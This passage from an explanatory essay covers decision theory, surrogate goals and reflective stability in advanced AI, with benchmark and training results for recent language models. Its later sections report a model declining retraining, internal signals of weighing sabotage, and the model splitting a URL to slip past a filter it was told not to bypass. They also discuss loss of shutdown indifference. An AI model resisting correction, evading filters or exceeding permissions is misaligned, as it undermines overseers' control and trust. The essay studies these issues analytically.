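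### How early commitments could rule it out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs could make this impossible first. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, to guard against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by allowing the AI to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans.

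Early commitments could also remove other agents' reasons to take part. An agent that already has a surrogate goal when it decides how much to demand has a reason to be moderate, because it could lose something from threats against the file. An agent that fixes its demands before adopting the goal doesn't yet care about the file, so it lacks this reason. Others might then suspect that it demanded more than it otherwise would have, and refuse to take part. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments about bargaining.

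In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (November 2026), DiGiovanni again named both dangers. He expects advanced AIs to be better able than people to carry out safe Pareto improvements, partly because they will be better at making commitments. But he thinks the dangers are greater if AI companies pay little attention to the subject or if AIs reason badly about it. In April, he and his colleagues had found that the models they tried were mostly poor at such reasoning, even when given a lot of background material. The center planned to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to work out which decisions developers should leave open. If surrogate goals do have to come first, an AI that rushes to fix its demands may be unable to adopt one later, an option it would keep by putting off all its bargaining commitments.

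## What reflective stability says about the goals of advanced AI

An AI that fixes its bargaining demands early may be unable to change them later, however intelligent it becomes. This complicates the popular view that agents able to rewrite themselves will keep doing so until they reach a design they no longer want to change. On that view, researchers could predict advanced AI by studying the stable designs and ignoring the ones that come before them.

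To predict an advanced AI's goals from reflective stability, we would need agents to keep their goals as they rewrite themselves and to arrive at a predictable decision theory. The stability requirement would also have to determine which goals they end up with. There is a good argument that some agents would keep their goals, but the rest has much weaker support.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

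In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more utility than continuing to search for a better one. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any capable goal-seeking system would have a similar reason to protect its goal, even without any special attachment to it. A paperclip maximizer, for example, won't make itself want staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

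The argument assumes that the agent judges the rewrite by its current goal. The hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described judges the rewrite by the goal it will have afterwards, so it gives itself a goal that is always satisfied.

The argument can also fail when others react to the goal itself. Omohundro noticed that an agent might deter attackers by making itself value revenge and letting them inspect the change. Suppose the paperclip maximizer would make a million paperclips if left alone, but expects an attack that would reduce this to 600,000. Valuing revenge would prevent the attack but reduce output by 10,000. The maximizer expects to make 990,000 paperclips if it changes its goal, so it does. Surrogate goals work in a similar way.

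Mistakes are another problem, since an agent that chooses slightly imperfectly can accept a successor that does terribly much later. And some agents have no single goal to protect. Imagine one that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can make itself consistent by reversing any one of these preferences:

- If it reverses the first, it likes B best.
- If it reverses the second, it likes C best.
- If it reverses the third, it likes A best.

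An agent's original preferences don't determine how to repair the inconsistencies in them, so the goal it ends up with may depend on which inconsistency it notices first.

It is therefore reasonable to expect an agent to preserve its goal if the goal is definite and the agent understands its own code well and controls how that code changes. Even such an agent may trade away part of its goal when other agents are watching.

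### Self-improvement need not fix a decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein explain why a capable system might not correct a poor decision theory by itself. They use what they call an optimization target, which combines an agent's preferences with its method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. Before the copying, the CDT agent would modify itself to cooperate with its copy, but afterwards it would not. Its preferences are the same at both times, but its method gives a different answer.

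An agent improves itself to achieve the goals it already has. A CDT agent will stop its goals from drifting further but won't replace them with better ones, which is why it remains vulnerable to retro blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers must get a system's decision method right as well as its preferences.

Garrabrant's argument that growing agents become updateless doesn't avoid this, because the result depends on the theory the agent started with.

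Perhaps training or competition would favor updatelessness even if reflection alone doesn't lead to it. Soto considered this for the training of a single AI and for dealings between AIs, both on Earth and in different galaxies. He couldn't tell in any of these cases whether the pressure would favor updatelessness or work against it.

He also pointed out that training rewards habits that work in training, and it is unclear what decision theory those habits would amount to in situations the AI has never met. Different training histories might produce different theories. There also isn't a single scale from updateful to updateless, since one agent might ignore the results of coin tosses but use the results of computations, while another does the opposite. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same level of updatelessness. He added that if they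 did make strong updateless commitments, this would probably be bad, because bargaining between them would become more complicated.

### Stability fits almost any goal

A reflectively stable agent can have a bad goal, as Yudkowsky showed with the paperclip maximizer. Reflective stability hardly limits what an agent can want. The stability proof for UDT 1.1 uses only the fact that two policies have the same expected utility, so it works for any utility function, whether the agent values paperclips, staples or human happiness.

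Learning that an AI is reflectively stable gives you very little information about its goal. If you thought it was three times as likely to want paperclips as staples, and both goals are equally stable, learning this shouldn't change that ratio.

The designs that stability rules out include some that people would like to keep. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, recall that early researchers looked for a utility function that was reflectively stable, pursued some outside goal and was indifferent to being shut down, but found none. A later proposal uses agents that have no preference between certain outcomes, but it depends on training this pattern into the AI very reliably. An AI that rewrote itself until it was stable might therefore lose its willingness to be switched off but keep the goal that made switching it off important.

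Someone who knew the agent's goal would still need to know more about its history. Suppose four agents want only money, and each rewrites itself once. On Tuesday, Omega copies each agent's code and works out whether the agent will pay in a counterfactual mugging. It tosses the coin on Thursday, and on Friday it announces heads and asks each agent for $100.

| Starting theory | Day of the rewrite | Belief about the coin at the rewrite | On Friday |
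|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Monday | 50% heads | Pays |
| CDT | Wednesday | 50% heads | Refuses |
| EDT | Wednesday | 50% heads | Pays |
| CDT | Monday | 95% heads | Refuses |

By Wednesday, Omega has already made its prediction. This stops the CDT agent, but not the EDT agent, from committing to pay. The last agent could still influence Omega, but it thinks heads is so likely that it values a policy of paying at −$45.

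All four may then see no reason to change further. Someone who knew only that they were stable and wanted money couldn't tell which of them would pay.

### What language models choose

Current AI systems provide some evidence about which decision theories training produces. Much of it comes from a set of questions that Oesterheld and others published in 2024, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision gives information about similar agents, such as copies of itself. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

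In the 2024 results, models that were better at the questions with correct answers also tended to agree more with EDT. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal follow-up, notes that every model in a June 2025 test took one box. It tests models from early 2026 and adds the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The simplest version of EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking if you enjoy it. The models took one box and smoked. FDT recommends both choices, but a more careful EDT agent, which already knows about its own desire to smoke, would also make them.

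In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, the company reported the same link between ability and agreement with EDT in its recent models. Letting a model think for longer raised both. Anthropic then examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

- In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's.
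- In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose their answer 10 times.

This suggests that the models may be moving toward FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. But Anthropic had no expert judgment of what FDT recommends in each case, and it warned that the model might have been responding to the fact that it was being tested. One of the 12 answers it published gives a reason to take that warning seriously. Asked about the scandal version of XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 recognized the problem, named the paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing, and gave refusal as the expected answer. A model can do this without being disposed to refuse a real blackmailer.

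The questions also provide little evidence about updatelessness. Cooper examined the questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT, and set aside those that also tested something else. Of the remaining 17, only two distinguished updateful EDT from updateless EDT and FDT. On 13, all three theories imply the same answer, so the model didn't fully agree with any of them.

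One of the questions she set aside shows how hard it is to measure a model's attitude. In it, an assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. The answer "no" counts as agreeing with CDT, and Opus 4.7 gave it all four times. But someone who rejects CDT could also think the assistant has no such duty.

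By August 2026, AI models knew the theories very well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 got 98% of the questions that have a correct answer right. They also ran 567 checks of whether models' stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Even the best models fell well short of full consistency. The theorems on stable agents mostly assume consistent probabilities and preferences, so a model can explain what an updateless agent would do without being the kind of agent the theorems describe.

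### How similar is similar enough?

Experiments in which models play games test something closer to behavior. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma. The similarity score ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model made ten decisions at each level.

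When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0%, cooperated steadily more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, then went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

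A similarity score doesn't settle what an agent should do, even if the agent accepts that its choice is evidence about the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a score of *b* means that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *b*. You still need to know what happens the rest of the time:

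- If the other player then defects, cooperating is worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate when *b* is above 50%.
- If the other player then does the opposite of what you do, cooperating is still worth 2*b* but defecting is worth *b* + 3(1 − *b*), so you should cooperate only when *b* is above 75%.

At 60%, the two assumptions lead to opposite choices. Kundu and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that most models that calculated in this way made the first assumption, but a few made the second. Others, such as GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as independent, as CDT does.

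The models also responded to details that should have mattered less. Some cooperated less often when the instructions described the players' differences instead of their similarities. Three cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The choice of test behind the score made little difference, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. If these models are following a decision theory, its recommendations depend a good deal on the wording of the problem.

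### Training can push the other way

Some kinds of training favor CDT, so AI may not settle on EDT or FDT as it becomes more capable, despite the trend toward them. Consider a program that learns Newcomb's problem by trial and error and repeats whatever has earned more than average. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box as long as the program usually takes only that box. When the program occasionally takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Training therefore makes it take both boxes more often, until the predictor stops filling the opaque box and the program gets $1,000 each time.

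*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, describes an experiment with the same feature. The researchers trained a language model, Kimi K2.6, on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. At each step the model made 16 attempts at a problem, and the researchers scored each by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

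Suppose half of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperating attempt meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defecting attempt meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it scores 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favors defection, as it does with any other mixture. Yet each attempt would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The training used only small games, so its effect carried over to abstract questions.

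The training changed Kimi's answers to some questions but not others. Kimi never answered that cooperating with a twin was irrational before training, but did so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it answered no every time, before and after training, and often reasoned its way to agreeing that cooperation is rational.

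The researchers chose a setup that would make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on problems quite like these, and that other training might easily override the effect. Still, the experiment shows that a model's attitude toward decision theory can change without the model reflecting on it. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose FDT in all 100 attempts. The models may have picked up FDT and the arguments for it from their training, so this result doesn't show that they discovered it by reflecting.

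### Retraining is different from self-rewriting

In the theory, an agent compares possible successors and builds the one it prefers. Developers change present systems through training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers toward outputs that score well, and then decide whether to use the result. The model in training doesn't choose its successor, though AI does a growing share of this work. Anthropic, for example, trained Mythos 5 partly on data that other models had generated, used models to grade some of the training tasks, and had Claude-based tools search the training records for bad behavior.

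That removes one of the main assumptions behind goal preservation. Two cooperators get a point each and two defectors get nothing, so an agent that cooperated with its copies and controlled its own code would have refused Kimi's training, but Kimi was not able to refuse it.

A model might still object to retraining or try to prevent it. Anthropic describes a simulated session in which an AI investigator led Mythos 5 through a kind of ritual for "releasing" its safety training, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would stop it from doing this again. Mythos 5 calmly declined and said it would not use sabotage or deception.

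Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Some of these mentioned weighing sabotage and treating the company as an adversary. The company warned against reading them as the model's real thoughts, because the tool sometimes produces false descriptions and the conversation was already about autonomy and retraining. It found no corresponding sabotage or serious resistance in the model's behavior, in this case or in its wider tests. Together, these findings are weak evidence that the model prefers to avoid change, and even weaker evidence that it would act on that preference.

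The difference may shrink if AIs start deciding how to train their successors. Even then, an AI that wanted to pass on its goal would have to instill it through training rather than copy it directly. The successor might learn a slightly different goal, a difficulty that most of the theory leaves out.

### Does alignment have to be reflectively stable?

If present systems don't rewrite themselves, developers may not need to make the systems' good behavior reflectively stable. Lucassen and colleagues considered this possibility in 2024. Common training methods aren't designed to produce such stability, yet they have made language models much better behaved. One popular plan is to keep AI safe just long enough for it to take over the remaining research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. If unstable alignment lasts that long, developers could leave the harder problem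 of making it stable to the AI.

Lucassen and colleagues described how it might not last. An agent on a long task has a stack of aims, each serving the one above. For example, it might read a file to find a bug, in order to fix a program, in order to help the user. When the agent learns something new, it should ideally reconsider one of these aims exactly when rethinking its plan from that aim would change what it does next. Reconsidering too early wastes time working out the same plan again, and reconsidering too late wastes time on a plan it will abandon. Getting better at long tasks should therefore bring an agent closer to this ideal.

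The habit is dangerous because it has no natural stopping point. An agent that follows the rule perfectly will also reconsider its top-level aim whenever doing so would change its actions. If its alignment is unstable, meaning that it would drop that aim on reflection, it will eventually reflect and drop it, even without editing its code.

They looked for early signs in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4. In one experiment, the models had to start by solving quadratic equations by factoring, which couldn't work, and switch to the quadratic formula when they got stuck. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether it was time to change methods. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched, as the argument predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

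In another experiment, the models said which card they preferred in every pair from a set of six cards in the game *Dominion*. The researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and asked the model whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. A third test, in which models had to find the best of three slot machines, showed no clear trend.

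These results show that the more capable model was more willing to revise its plans and make its preferences consistent, but not that it would abandon its alignment. A player who removes a cycle from their preferences among cards does so to win, so their main goal stays the same. The measurements were also fragile, since different ways of asking whether to change methods gave quite different answers.

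The models of 2026 can carry out the kind of long task the argument was about, so we can check whether the predicted failure has appeared. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while working for a user, and that its internal activity suggests it represents them as out of bounds. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly, but when a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch some figures, it split the web address into pieces to get past the filter. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

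These are real alignment failures, but the filter example doesn't look like the one Lucassen and colleagues feared, in which a model reconsiders its highest aim and rejects it. If anything, this model reflected too little, and kept pursuing a small part of its task after encountering a rule that should have stopped it. So far, the evidence gives some support to the view that unstable alignment can survive a good deal of progress, and shows that alignment can fail for more ordinary reasons first.

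Relying on this for long would be unwise. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Most conversations also start from the same trained model, so if a model changed its aims in one conversation, the change would usually end there. An AI that kept its conclusions from one task to the next would have more opportunity to reconsider its aims and act on the result. If it also helped to design its successors, it could build the result into them. Handing alignment research to AI could therefore make stability start to matter.
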